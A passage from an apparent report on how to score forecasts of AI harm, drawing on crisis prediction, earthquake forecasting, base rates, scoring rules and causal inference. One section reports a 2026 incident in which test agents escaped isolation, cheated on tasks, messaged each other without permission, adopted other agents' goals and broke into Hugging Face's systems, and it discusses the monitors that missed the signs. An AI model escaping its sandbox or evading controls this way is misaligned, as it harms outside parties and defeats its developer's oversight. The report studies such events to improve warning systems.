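| Frankel and Rose | 11% | No |
| Sachs, Tornell and Velasco (best version) | 5% | No |

The Kaminsky model most closely resembles a capability threshold. It tracks 15 monthly indicators, including exports, foreign reserves and the exchange rate. Each indicator gives a signal when it crosses a threshold, which the economists set to keep false signals low relative to good ones. The model combines the signals, giving more weight to the more reliable indicators, and estimates the chance of a crisis within 24 months. An analyst working in April 1997 could set the thresholds using signals only up to April 1995, because the 24 months after any later signal had not yet passed.

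With an alarm level of 25 percent, the model raised 83 alarms in 460 country-months. A crisis followed 37 percent of the alarms and 24 percent of the months without an alarm. The model raised no alarm in three-quarters of the months that preceded a crisis. Throughout 1996, its estimated risk was below 17 percent for Thailand and Indonesia but above 30 percent for Brazil and the Philippines, which were not in crisis by its definition. The 460 observations also provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, because they come from only 23 countries and the 24-month windows for neighboring months mostly overlap.

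The other two models failed in ways that a claim form might have exposed early. Frankel and Rose defined a crash as a large fall in the yearly exchange rate. The Asian devaluations came so late in 1997 that none of the countries had a crash that year by this definition. Berg and Pattillo had to score the model on the size of the depreciation instead. The model by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had explained 69 percent of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data for the same 20 countries, one of the model's main effects was no longer significant.

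Tornell later published a modified version that, when fitted to the 1994 crisis alone, predicted the 1997 crises well. But he chose the modifications after 1997. Berg and Pattillo argue that small changes like these determined whether the model failed or succeeded, and that only events after a model is designed test it hard enough. When they added two variables to the Kaminsky model and raised the explained share from 28 to 36 percent, they too knew which countries the crises had hit.

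The verdict on the Kaminsky model depended partly on what it was compared with. In the abstract of their working paper, Pattillo and Berg (1998) called the results "somewhat encouraging" and the model's forecasts useful, at least compared with a naive benchmark. A year later they called the forecasts "somewhat informative though still not reliable". Both descriptions are fair. A statement written in 1996 of what would count as failure would have settled whether 37 percent against 24 percent was good enough.

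### Registered earthquake forecasts

Seismologists routinely register their forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), a research network, has participants agree in advance on the region, the range of magnitudes, the official earthquake catalog and the scoring tests. Modelers then submit their forecasts as fixed tables or as computer code, which a testing center runs without their involvement. The tests score forecasts only against earthquakes that occur after submission. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports that the network ran 27 models automatically in this way from August 2007 to August 2018.

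One of its experiments shows the risk of relying on tests against past events. Researchers had built hybrid models by multiplying several California earthquake forecasts together, and on past earthquakes some of the hybrids did significantly better than the benchmark, a simpler model that forecasts larger earthquakes near places that have had many small ones. *Prospective Evaluation of Multiplicative Hybrid Earthquake Forecast Models for California* then scored 16 hybrids on the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more between 2011 and 2020. None was significantly more informative than the benchmark. Forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a small improvement, but the earlier advantage had come from a fit that did not hold in the new period.

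The network scores the number, location and size of earthquakes separately, which helps modelers see what to fix. Early results in *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023), based on nearly 600 earthquakes, show that most of the daily models predicted too many earthquakes, especially in quiet periods, but predicted their locations well. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) have since published ten years of next-day forecasts in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*. The database will help people build better models, but they will need new earthquakes to test those models.

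AI companies could copy most of these rules. An outside body could hold the frozen tests, run them on each new model, and publish dated forecasts. The earthquake catalog is harder to copy. Seismometers in California record nearly every earthquake of this size, whether or not anyone predicted it. An intrusion may go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice may not know that AI was involved.

### Scoring the Hugging Face intrusion

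In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models when AI agents running on them escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's working systems. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. In its August 2026 technical report, it attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release, and some to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By July, OpenAI had been treating at least one model as High in cybersecurity for five months. The intrusion could count as a hit for that warning or as a harm outside the stated pathway.

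OpenAI's framework describes two ways High capability could lead to harm. First, malicious people could use a model to automate existing kinds of attack and carry out more of them. That didn't happen in July, when the agents were trying to pass a test and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Second, a model that can also work for long periods without direction could get around OpenAI's own controls, such as isolation and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. This is close to what happened, and OpenAI deserves some credit for describing it 15 months earlier. But the harm it described was to OpenAI's management of its own models' risks, and in July the agents also broke into another company.

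The event differs from the claim in other ways too. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, but it attributes the intrusion to two other models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* associates High capability with existing pathways to severe harm and reserves "unprecedented new pathways" for Critical. Yet in its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident", when it had not classified any model as Critical.

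The three cyber tests also measured only part of the danger. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four behaviors that contributed to the incident: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The agents needed hacking skill to get as far as they did, but an equally skilled model that gave up on seemingly impossible tasks might have done no harm.

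Counting this as a successful prediction would be generous. OpenAI had anticipated part of the mechanism, but it had not said how likely an intrusion was, by what date it would occur, or who the target would be. The event is better evidence for a narrower point in OpenAI's first statement, that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. It can't show that models above the High threshold cause more harm than models below it, because that requires comparing the two groups. OpenAI could now add intrusions by its own agents to the stated harms, but the new claim would be based partly on the July event, so only later events could test it.

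The official account also changed as people investigated the event. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, so anyone scoring OpenAI's alarm on 18 July would have had no reason to count it. OpenAI's first statement said that the agents had wanted the test solutions. Five weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. METR estimated that about 700 agents took part.

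METR's work shows why the claim form should name a judge in advance. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts that the company chose to share. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgment calls during drafting. An agreement made before the event would have reduced that pressure.

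A better indicator may have been available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unauthorized messages between agents and successful attempts to reach the internet to May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. An alarm that went off whenever an agent got past a control would have given a few weeks' warning, which is much more useful than a classification from February.

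But people identified these signs as important only after the intrusion. To judge them as an indicator, OpenAI would need to count how often agents got past a control and nothing serious followed. OpenAI also used lessons from the investigation to improve an automated monitor of its agents' reasoning. It applied the monitor to a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that unauthorized communication had increased as training went on. This result is promising, but so far it describes only a past run. OpenAI could freeze the monitor, choose an alarm level, and publish the readings from its next ten training runs before anyone knows how those models behave.

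## Scoring warnings of rare harms

An automated monitor like OpenAI's could be quite accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. When harm is rare, there are so many more harmless cases than harmful ones that wrongly flagging a modest share of the harmless cases produces more alarms than correctly flagging every harmful one.

### False alarms and the base rate

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 released AI models later lead to serious harm. An indicator with 90 percent sensitivity flags 9 of the 10 harmful models. If its specificity is also 90 percent, it wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless models, so 9 of the 108 flagged models, or 8.3 percent, are harmful. If only 1 model in 1,000 were harmful, the same indicator would still flag about 101 models, but the expected share of correct flags would fall to about 0.9 percent.

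Odds give the same answer faster. Before the test, the odds that a model is harmful are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely for a harmful model as for a harmless one (90 percent against 10), so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 11. For half of the flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 percent, a flag would have to be 99 times as likely for a harmful model as for a harmless one. With sensitivity still at 90 percent, the indicator could flag only 0.9 percent of harmless models instead of 10 percent. Raising sensitivity alone, so that the indicator caught all 10 harmful models, would increase the share of correct flags only from 8.3 to 9.2 percent.

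The flags are still informative. Only 1 of the 892 unflagged models is harmful, so a flagged model is about 74 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. But nobody can turn a flag into a probability without a base rate, and company thresholds don't supply one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that these thresholds generally work as yes-or-no cut-offs that class a model as either risky or safe. A few companies do give numbers. For example, the threshold set by Magic, an AI developer, includes a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding new security holes. But that number measures ability, so it can't be used to tell whether the chance of serious harm is 8 percent or 0.9 percent.

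### Setting the alarm level from costs

Whether 92 percent false alarms is too many depends on how much it costs to respond to them. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains a simple model that weather forecasters use for this, with examples such as ice on a road. Protecting against the event costs C, whether or not it happens. Doing nothing costs L, but only if the event happens. If the probability of the event is q, doing nothing costs qL on average, so protecting is cheaper when q is greater than C/L.

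Suppose that restricting a flagged AI model costs $2 million in security work and lost sales, and that serious harm costs $100 million. C/L is then 2 percent. In the first example a flag means an 8.3 percent chance of harm, so the developer should act on it even though 92 percent of the alarms are false. In the second example a flag means a 0.9 percent chance, and the developer should not act. The totals for all 1,000 models show the same thing:

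| Policy | Cost with 10 harmful models | Cost with 1 harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Act on every flag, averting the whole loss | $316 million | $212 million |
| Act on every flag, averting half the loss | $766 million | $257 million |
| Act on every model | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |

The 2 percent alarm level assumes that acting averts the whole loss. That is optimistic for AI, since an attacker who loses access to one model may switch to another. If acting averts only half the loss, it saves $50 million instead of $100 million, and the alarm level doubles to 4 percent. The first alarm still justifies action, and would do so as long as the restriction averted at least about 24 percent of the loss. But if C/L were 5 percent, a restriction that averted half the loss would be justified only if the chance of harm were at least 10 percent,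 and the first alarm would no longer be enough.

Richardson points out that the model is limited by its assumptions that people can put numbers on the consequences and that they care only about their average expense over the long run. Both assumptions are hard to defend for catastrophic harm, which has no agreed monetary value and may leave no long run to average over. A government that especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes should act at a lower probability than C/L suggests. Because a developer bears most of C while victims bear most of L, a developer that counts only its own expenses will set the alarm level too high.

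The rule also needs roughly accurate probabilities. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that an alarm level chosen from past performance may do less well than expected if conditions change or if the past sample was small. With AI models, conditions do change and the past sample is small.

### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a scoring rule under which she expects her best score when she reports what she believes. The two most common rules of this kind are the Brier score and the log score.

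The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In the first example, the harm happens with ten of the 1,000 models. A forecaster who gives every model a 1 percent chance scores 0.0099. One who gives every model a zero chance scores 0.0100, which is almost the same, even though a zero forecast means the harm is impossible.

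The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave zero probability to a harm that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. The log score also distinguishes less extreme errors more clearly than the Brier score does. If one forecaster gives a model a 1 percent chance of causing harm, another gives it 0.01 percent, and the harm occurs, their Brier penalties are 0.98 and 1.00, while their log penalties in base 2 are 6.6 and 13.3. Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call this score "ignorance" and show that it is equivalent to the expected return from placing bets in proportion to the forecast probabilities.

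For severe harms, the log score is probably the more useful of the two, because the difference between a probability of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 can determine whether a safeguard is justified. But a single event can dominate the result. If only one harm occurs in ten years, the ranking of forecasters may depend mostly on the probability each assigned to harm from the model involved.

A Brier or log score means little until it is compared with the score of a plain base-rate forecast. The skill score is the improvement over that forecast, as a share of the gap between its score and a perfect one. Suppose a forecaster uses the indicator to give flagged models an 8.3 percent chance of harm and unflagged models a 0.11 percent chance. Her skill is 7 percent by the Brier score and 31 percent by the log score. Because the same indicator can produce such different figures, anyone who reports skill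 has to say which score they used.

### Curves that hide the base rate

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve instead shows how well an indicator separates harmful cases from harmless ones. It plots the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the alarm level moves from strict to loose. The area under the curve is the ranking score from the conflict studies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

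The indicator with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity has an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, which would impress most readers of a conflict study. The area is the same whether 10 models in 1,000 are harmful or only 1. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that the ROC curve alone doesn't show what share of alarms are correct.

The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against recall, another name for sensitivity. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains how this curve shifts with the ratio of harmful to harmless cases, while the ROC curve does not change. With one harmful case for every 10 harmless ones, the indicator's precision is 47 percent. With one for every 100, it is 8 percent. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns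 that a precision-recall curve drawn from a test set with too high a share of harmful cases will make the system look better than it is in real use. The Political Instability Task Force's matched sample would have had this problem.

Richardson gives a real example of the two views in conflict. A European system forecast heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2 percent, five days ahead. Its ROC skill score, which rescales the ROC area so that guessing gets zero, was 0.65, but its Brier skill score was only 0.06. Richardson explains that the Brier skill score equals the forecast's average value to users whose C/L ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and most of those users would find protection against a 2 percent event too expensive whatever the forecast. The ROC skill score is close to the forecast's value to the user who benefits most, whose C/L equals the base rate. A high ROC area therefore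 shows that some user could benefit from the alarm, but not which user.

With 10 harmful models in 1,000, the invented indicator is useful to anyone whose C/L is between 0.11 and 8.3 percent. Anyone with a lower C/L should restrict every model, whether or not it is flagged. With 1 harmful model in 1,000, the useful range falls to about 0.01 to 0.9 percent. Richardson lists C/L ratios from studies of real decisions: about 3 percent for drying raisins, 2 to 5 percent for protecting orchards, 1 to 12 percent for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 12.5 percent for gritting winter roads. These ratios are all above 0.9 percent, so the indicator would be of no use to someone with any of them when only 1 model in 1,000 is harmful, despite its ROC area of 0.90.

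Researchers disagree about which curve to prefer. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) calls it somewhat surprising that people still recommend precision-recall curves for rare outcomes. It also says that neither ROC curves nor its own modified precision-recall curve directly shows where to set the alarm threshold. That last point is right, which is why the cost calculation is necessary. But for a security team that has to investigate every alarm, precision determines the workload.

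Precision and recall can also mislead when an indicator produces repeated readings. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) describes a system that makes ten predictions before each event. It gets all ten right for half the events and all ten wrong for the rest, so it misses half the events. Another system with nearly the same counts of right and wrong predictions can catch every event. A monitor that reads AI agents' reasoning all day would have the same problem. Its operators should count the incidents it caught rather than treat every suspicious message as a separate success.

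### What a quiet record proves

For the worst harms, there may be no events to score, only a series of models that have caused none. If each model independently has a probability p of causing serious harm, the probability that 30 models cause none is (1 − p)^30. This equals 5 percent when p is about 9.5 percent, so the 95 percent upper limit on the risk is about 10 percent per model. If the risk were higher than that, at least one of the 30 models would cause serious harm more than 95 percent of the time.

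By the "rule of three", the upper 95 percent confidence limit on an event's probability is about 3/n after n cases without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read a report of zero complications, or who have not yet had a disaster with some operation. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases. It takes 300 models without harm to bring the limit down to 1 percent, and 3,000 to reach 0.1 percent. Five years without harm, treated as five independent trials, are compatible with an annual chance of harm as high as 45 percent by the exact calculation.

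The 95 percent confidence level is only a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other levels. For 30 harmless models, the upper limit is about 5 percent at 80 percent confidence and about 14 percent at 99 percent.

With C/L at 2 percent, a developer who used the upper limit as a cautious estimate in the cost calculation would restrict every model until about 150 had passed without harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such caution can lead to worse decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They recommend a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst states what she believed before seeing the data (her prior), updates it on the harm-free record, and uses the whole resulting distribution.

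Priors meant to contain no information can also lead to different estimates. If the analyst starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, her estimate after 30 harmless models is 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent. If she uses the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, her estimate is 1.6 percent. The 2 percent alarm level falls between the two, so the decision depends on a technical choice that few policymakers would notice. She would do better to base her prior on what is known about similar technologies and defend that choice openly, though experts may disagree just as widely about new kinds of AI harm.

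Upper limits cause further trouble in a risk model with several steps. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism beyond the 5 percent level intended for each. If an analyst combined an upper limit for the chance that an attacker gets a model with another for the chance that the attack works, the result would no longer be a 95 percent limit.

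### Related models and unseen harm

The calculation so far assumes that the 30 models are independent, but real models rarely are. Suppose the 30 are really six base models and four modified versions of each, and that the versions share every flaw that matters. The record then contains only six independent trials, and the upper limit rises from about 10 percent to 39 percent. Real families of models probably fall between these extremes. Harms may also cluster. A new method for removing safeguards could make many models dangerous in the same week, so a long quiet period is less reassuring than it would be if failures came one at a time.

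The same question affects how to score expert forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These categories overlap, since AI help with a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would be only 15 percent, and such a period would be strong evidence against the forecasts. The highest of these averages was 21.5 percent, so if one event would trigger all the categories together, the chance of five years without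 a catastrophe could be nearly 80 percent, and such a period would be very weak evidence against the forecasts.

Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures are also conditional on organizations and governments adding no further AI-specific safeguards. If governments do add some, nobody will be able to score these forecasts cleanly.

A record with no reported harms may also mean that nobody looked hard enough. When a drug trial reports zero harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of people report no burglaries with one where 10 percent do and the rest give no answer. Both records contain zero burglaries, but only the first suggests that burglary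 is rare.

The correction is simple if the detection rate, the share of harms that investigators detect, is known. For 30 models with no recorded harm, a detection rate of 50 percent doubles the upper limit on the true risk to 19 percent. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the limit is 95 percent, so the lack of recorded harm rules out almost nothing. Nobody knows the detection rate for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as an area where little or no incident data exists. The problem is worse for recent models, since a model released last month has had little time to cause harm or for anyone to trace the harm back to it.

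### Near misses and smaller incidents

Analysts can get more data by counting events that resemble the severe harm but do less damage. An indicator that flags 9 of 10 harmful models has an estimated sensitivity of 90 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 55 to almost 100 percent. If the indicator had flagged 90 of 100 models that led to smaller intrusions, the interval would narrow to between 82 and 95 percent. The extra data are useful if the indicator works about as well for severe intrusions as for small ones.

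Near misses are less useful for estimating how often severe harm occurs. Suppose investigators record 200 small intrusions in two years and none becomes severe. By the rule of three, no more than 1.5 percent of small intrusions become severe, which at 100 intrusions a year allows up to 1.5 severe ones a year. But two years without a severe intrusion give the same limit (3 divided by 2) on their own, so counting the small intrusions adds nothing. To improve the estimate, investigators have to find out what stopped the small intrusions. If a separate control blocked each one, and tests show that the control fails one time in 1,000, they have reason to lower the estimate.

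Small incidents are most informative when they share causes with the severe harm. Jackson and colleagues describe two campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work of an espionage operation. An attack that shut down hospitals could use much the same skills and tools. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a risk model only data from before such campaigns and checking whether it predicts them. The test is sensible, but anyone who designs the model today already knows about both campaigns.

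The Hugging Face intrusion is a near miss for only some harms. It shares causes with an AI system escaping its developer's control, since the agents got past isolation and cooperated without permission. It is much weaker evidence about criminals using AI, because no criminal was involved and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers would face. Incidents that have even less in common with a biological attack, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, don't help estimate the chance of one, however many occur.

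Geer (2015), a security researcher, describes an older near miss that no incident count would have included. The Nimda virus appeared on 18 September 2001, spread in five ways, and left a back door on the machines it infected. An older virus, E911, still available online, made modems dial the US emergency number repeatedly. Geer argues that anyone who had sent E911 through Nimda's back doors could have shut down emergency calls across the country, and that only luck prevented it. The scale of that hypothetical attack is his own judgment, but he is right that defenders had not modeled the five methods in combination, so even good data on each method would not have predicted how fast Nimda spread.

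Geer also claims that a day without a major attack does not make one less likely tomorrow. Taken literally, this is too strong, because if conditions stay the same, each quiet day should slightly lower a sensible estimate of the risk. His better argument is that conditions change and that losses from cyberattacks have a heavy tail, so a few enormous events can account for much of the total. Small incidents can then become rarer while the total danger grows. He quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that nuclear bombs are not safer than ordinary shells just because they explode less often.

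Public incident databases can include near misses. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or "near harm" involving an AI system, and the OECD separates incidents, which lead to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. But the AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are unlikely to hear about an attack that a company blocked. A company that reports its near misses will also look worse than one that hides them. Drug regulators have had the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

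A count of incidents also needs a denominator. Geer discusses a 2015 paper in which Eric Jardine argues that cybercrime looked much less alarming once divided by the size of the internet. For AI, the number of models is a poor denominator, because one model may run as ten agents or ten million. Hours of use by agents with internet access would be a better denominator for intrusions, but developers would have to publish them. Without such a figure, a rise in recorded incidents could reflect more danger, more use or more reporting.

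## Telling a driver of harm from its confounders

Air pressure falls before a storm and moves a barometer's needle, so the needle can be used to predict the storm, but holding it still won't stop the rain. Training compute and test scores may likewise predict AI-enabled harm without causing it. If so, they can be used for forecasting as long as the relationship lasts, but limiting them won't reduce the harm.

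Forecasters also need to know the cause when conditions change. A barometer carried up a mountain reads low even in fine weather, because altitude also lowers the pressure. Forecasts based on compute will similarly go wrong if developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute. A forecaster who knows that compute mattered only because it made models more capable can switch to measuring capability before the forecasts fail.

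The cause also matters when people use a forecast to decide who gets protection. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that predicted a low risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Its developers hoped to use it to choose patients who could safely stay at home. But so few asthma patients had died because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Keeping them at home because of their low scores would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk. An AI model may likewise have a clean record because of strict safeguards, and a company that relaxed them because of that record would be making the same mistake.

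### A causal diagram for compute and incidents

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For training compute and AI incidents, a simple version has these arrows:

| Cause | Direct effects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | More compute, users, reporting effort and defenses | Chips get cheaper, more people hear about AI, authorities open reporting channels, and companies patch their systems |
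| Training compute | More general capability | Larger training runs have so far produced more capable models |
| General capability | More users, more successful attacks, better defenses | People prefer better models, and both attackers and defenders can use them |
| Number of users | More incidents, and more compute the next year | More users include more criminals, and users' fees pay for training |
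| Defenses | Fewer incidents | Defenders stop some attacks |
| Reporting effort | More recorded incidents | Investigators find and log a larger share |

Calendar time is a confounder because it stands for everything that changes over the years. Compute grows, and so do the number of users and the effort put into reporting, which increase recorded incidents. General capability is a mediator, a step through which compute affects incidents.

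Whether a quantity is a driver or a confounder can depend on the indicator. General capability raises a model's score on a hacking test, and it also attracts users, some of whom commit fraud that involves no hacking. It is therefore a confounder when an analyst asks whether hacking skill drives fraud. Its effect is hard to remove because so many test scores rise together. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that even scores on safety benchmarks often track general capability, so a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety.

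If police open an online reporting portal in the year a large model comes out, reported crime may rise even if the model had no effect. Defenses can also hide a real effect. If better models double the number of attacks while defenders halve the share that succeed, the number of successful attacks stays the same, although it would have halved without the better models.

An analyst can also create a false association by choosing the wrong cases. A collider is a common effect of two quantities, and selecting cases by a collider makes its causes look related. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a phone app that collected data on covid infections. If people who exercised little and people with symptoms were both more likely to use the app, then the users who exercised more would include an unusually large share of infected people, and exercise would seem to raise the risk of infection.

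An incident database could have the same flaw. Suppose 10 of 100 high-compute models and 10 of 100 low-compute models cause harm, so compute makes no difference. If researchers enter every high-compute model because it is famous, but enter a low-compute model only if it has caused harm, their database will show harm from 10 of 100 high-compute models and 10 of 10 low-compute ones.

### Four years in which everything grew

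The shared upward trend is the confounder that causes the most trouble for compute. In this invented example, compute for each year means the amount used in that year's largest training run.

| Year | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Users (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 800 | 800 | 1 |

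The logarithms of compute and incidents have a correlation of about 0.996, where 1 is a perfect straight line. The fitted line implies that ten times as much compute goes with about 4.2 times as many incidents. But incidents per user stay constant, so the growth in users is enough to account for the whole rise. Incidents also double every year, so their logarithm correlates even more closely with the calendar year than with compute, at exactly 1.

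Comparing yearly changes removes a steady trend that two quantities share. Compute quadrupled between years 2 and 3 and grew by a factor of 2.5 in each of the other two intervals. If compute drove incidents as the fitted line implies, incidents would have risen by about 137 percent in the middle interval and 77 percent in the others. They rose by 100 percent in all three. This is evidence against the fitted line, but it is weak because it rests on only three changes.

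Dividing incidents by the number of users can show whether compute drives harm only if compute doesn't affect the number of users. But better models attract users. Suppose that if compute had stayed at its first-year level, the weaker models would have drawn only 300 million users by year 4. At one incident per million users, there would have been 300 incidents instead of 800. The growth in compute would then have caused 500 of the 800 incidents, but dividing by users removes this entire effect because the number of users is a mediator, and the rate per user is the same with or without the growth.

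Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A legislator considering a cap on compute needs the total effect (500 incidents in this example), which includes the effect of the extra users. A company deciding whether to monitor each account on its new model more closely needs the direct effect (zero in this example), which is the effect when the number of users stays fixed.

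The number of users can also be both a confounder and a mediator, because this year's fees pay for next year's training run. An analyst can partly separate the two roles by adjusting for the number of users before the training run but not after it. This requires data on many models or countries, because four yearly totals are too few.

Adjusting for a mediator has already misled policymakers in medicine. A study of more than 17 million adults in the UK found that, after adjustment for other factors, current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think this was probably because the factors included respiratory disease, which smoking causes. Although the study was published with a warning against reading it causally, France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

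### Income and civil conflict

One of the best-known findings in conflict research is that poor countries have more civil conflict. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, using income per person in 1991 to predict conflict in 175 countries between 1992 and 2017. When income was the only predictor, countries with twice the income were about 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a conflict, defined as at least 25 battle deaths in a year. When they added political rights and infant mortality, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. For civil wars, defined as at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, adding the country's years of peace up to 1991 cut the difference from about 4 points to 1.

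Jetter and colleagues chose these regressions by hand to illustrate the problem and call them a "straw-man", so other controls may well change the result less. Even these regressions don't show that income doesn't matter. Infant mortality is strongly correlated with income in these data (−0.82), and it may be part of how poverty leads to conflict or another measure of poverty. In either case, adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The smaller estimate is also much less precise, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of about 9 points for each doubling of income to an increase of about 1.

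The number of years a country has been at peace is harder to classify. A past war makes a country poorer and makes another war more likely, so it confounds the link between poverty and war. But poverty may have helped cause the past war, which would make that war a mediator too.

Jetter and colleagues then ran a statistical search through all 17 billion combinations of 34 variables. Past conflict was the strongest predictor, and economic and political factors were less relevant than colonial origin and religion. The search estimates how likely each variable is to have predictive power, but it can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator, because either can improve a prediction. The analyst has to make that distinction using what she knows about how wars start.

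### Giving access by lottery

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) calls an effect identifiable if an analyst can recover it from the available data under stated assumptions. The paper notes that comparing average outcomes across large language models (LLMs) doesn't show the effect of sending a request to one model instead of another. Comparing misuse records across models has the same problem. If criminals prefer a certain model, it will have a bad record even if it helps them no more than its rivals would. More records of the same kind will make the comparison more precise but won't remove this bias.

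Assigning access to AI by lottery separates the effect of access from its confounders. With enough people, the winners and losers will be alike on average in skill, motive and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from access. The main assumption is that the losers stay without AI and that the winners' use doesn't affect the losers.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran an experiment of this kind with its customer service staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) separates the effect of having access to an AI assistant from the effect of using it. Staff with access often didn't use the assistant, so the effect of use was about four times the effect of access. Use cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 32.3 percent and the length of the chat by 4.2 percent. These figures depend on the assumption that access changes the work only through use. The effect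 of access is an estimate of what a rule on access could change, while the effect of use is closer to how much the AI helps a determined criminal.

The AI assistant made almost no difference to how often customers came back within three days. Staff worked faster, but the company's rules still limited what they could do for a customer. AI might likewise speed up an attacker's preparations without increasing the damage if a defense blocks the last step.

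To apply the design to harm, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people using ordinary tools such as web search, AI working alone, and people using AI. The uplift ratio is the result for people with AI divided by the result for people without it. If 30 percent of people with AI complete a task and 10 percent of people without it do, the ratio is 3. If AI alone also succeeds 30 percent of the time, the participants may have just passed on its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

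Researchers have run randomized trials like this in biology. The trials have to use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, so they can show that AI makes people more able to do harm, but not how many people would try or how many attempts defenders would stop.

### Releases that reach some places first

Researchers can't randomly assign AI access to criminals, but companies often release a model in some countries before others. An analyst can then compare the change in harm in countries that have the model with the change in countries that don't have it yet. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that harm would have followed the same trend in both groups without the model.

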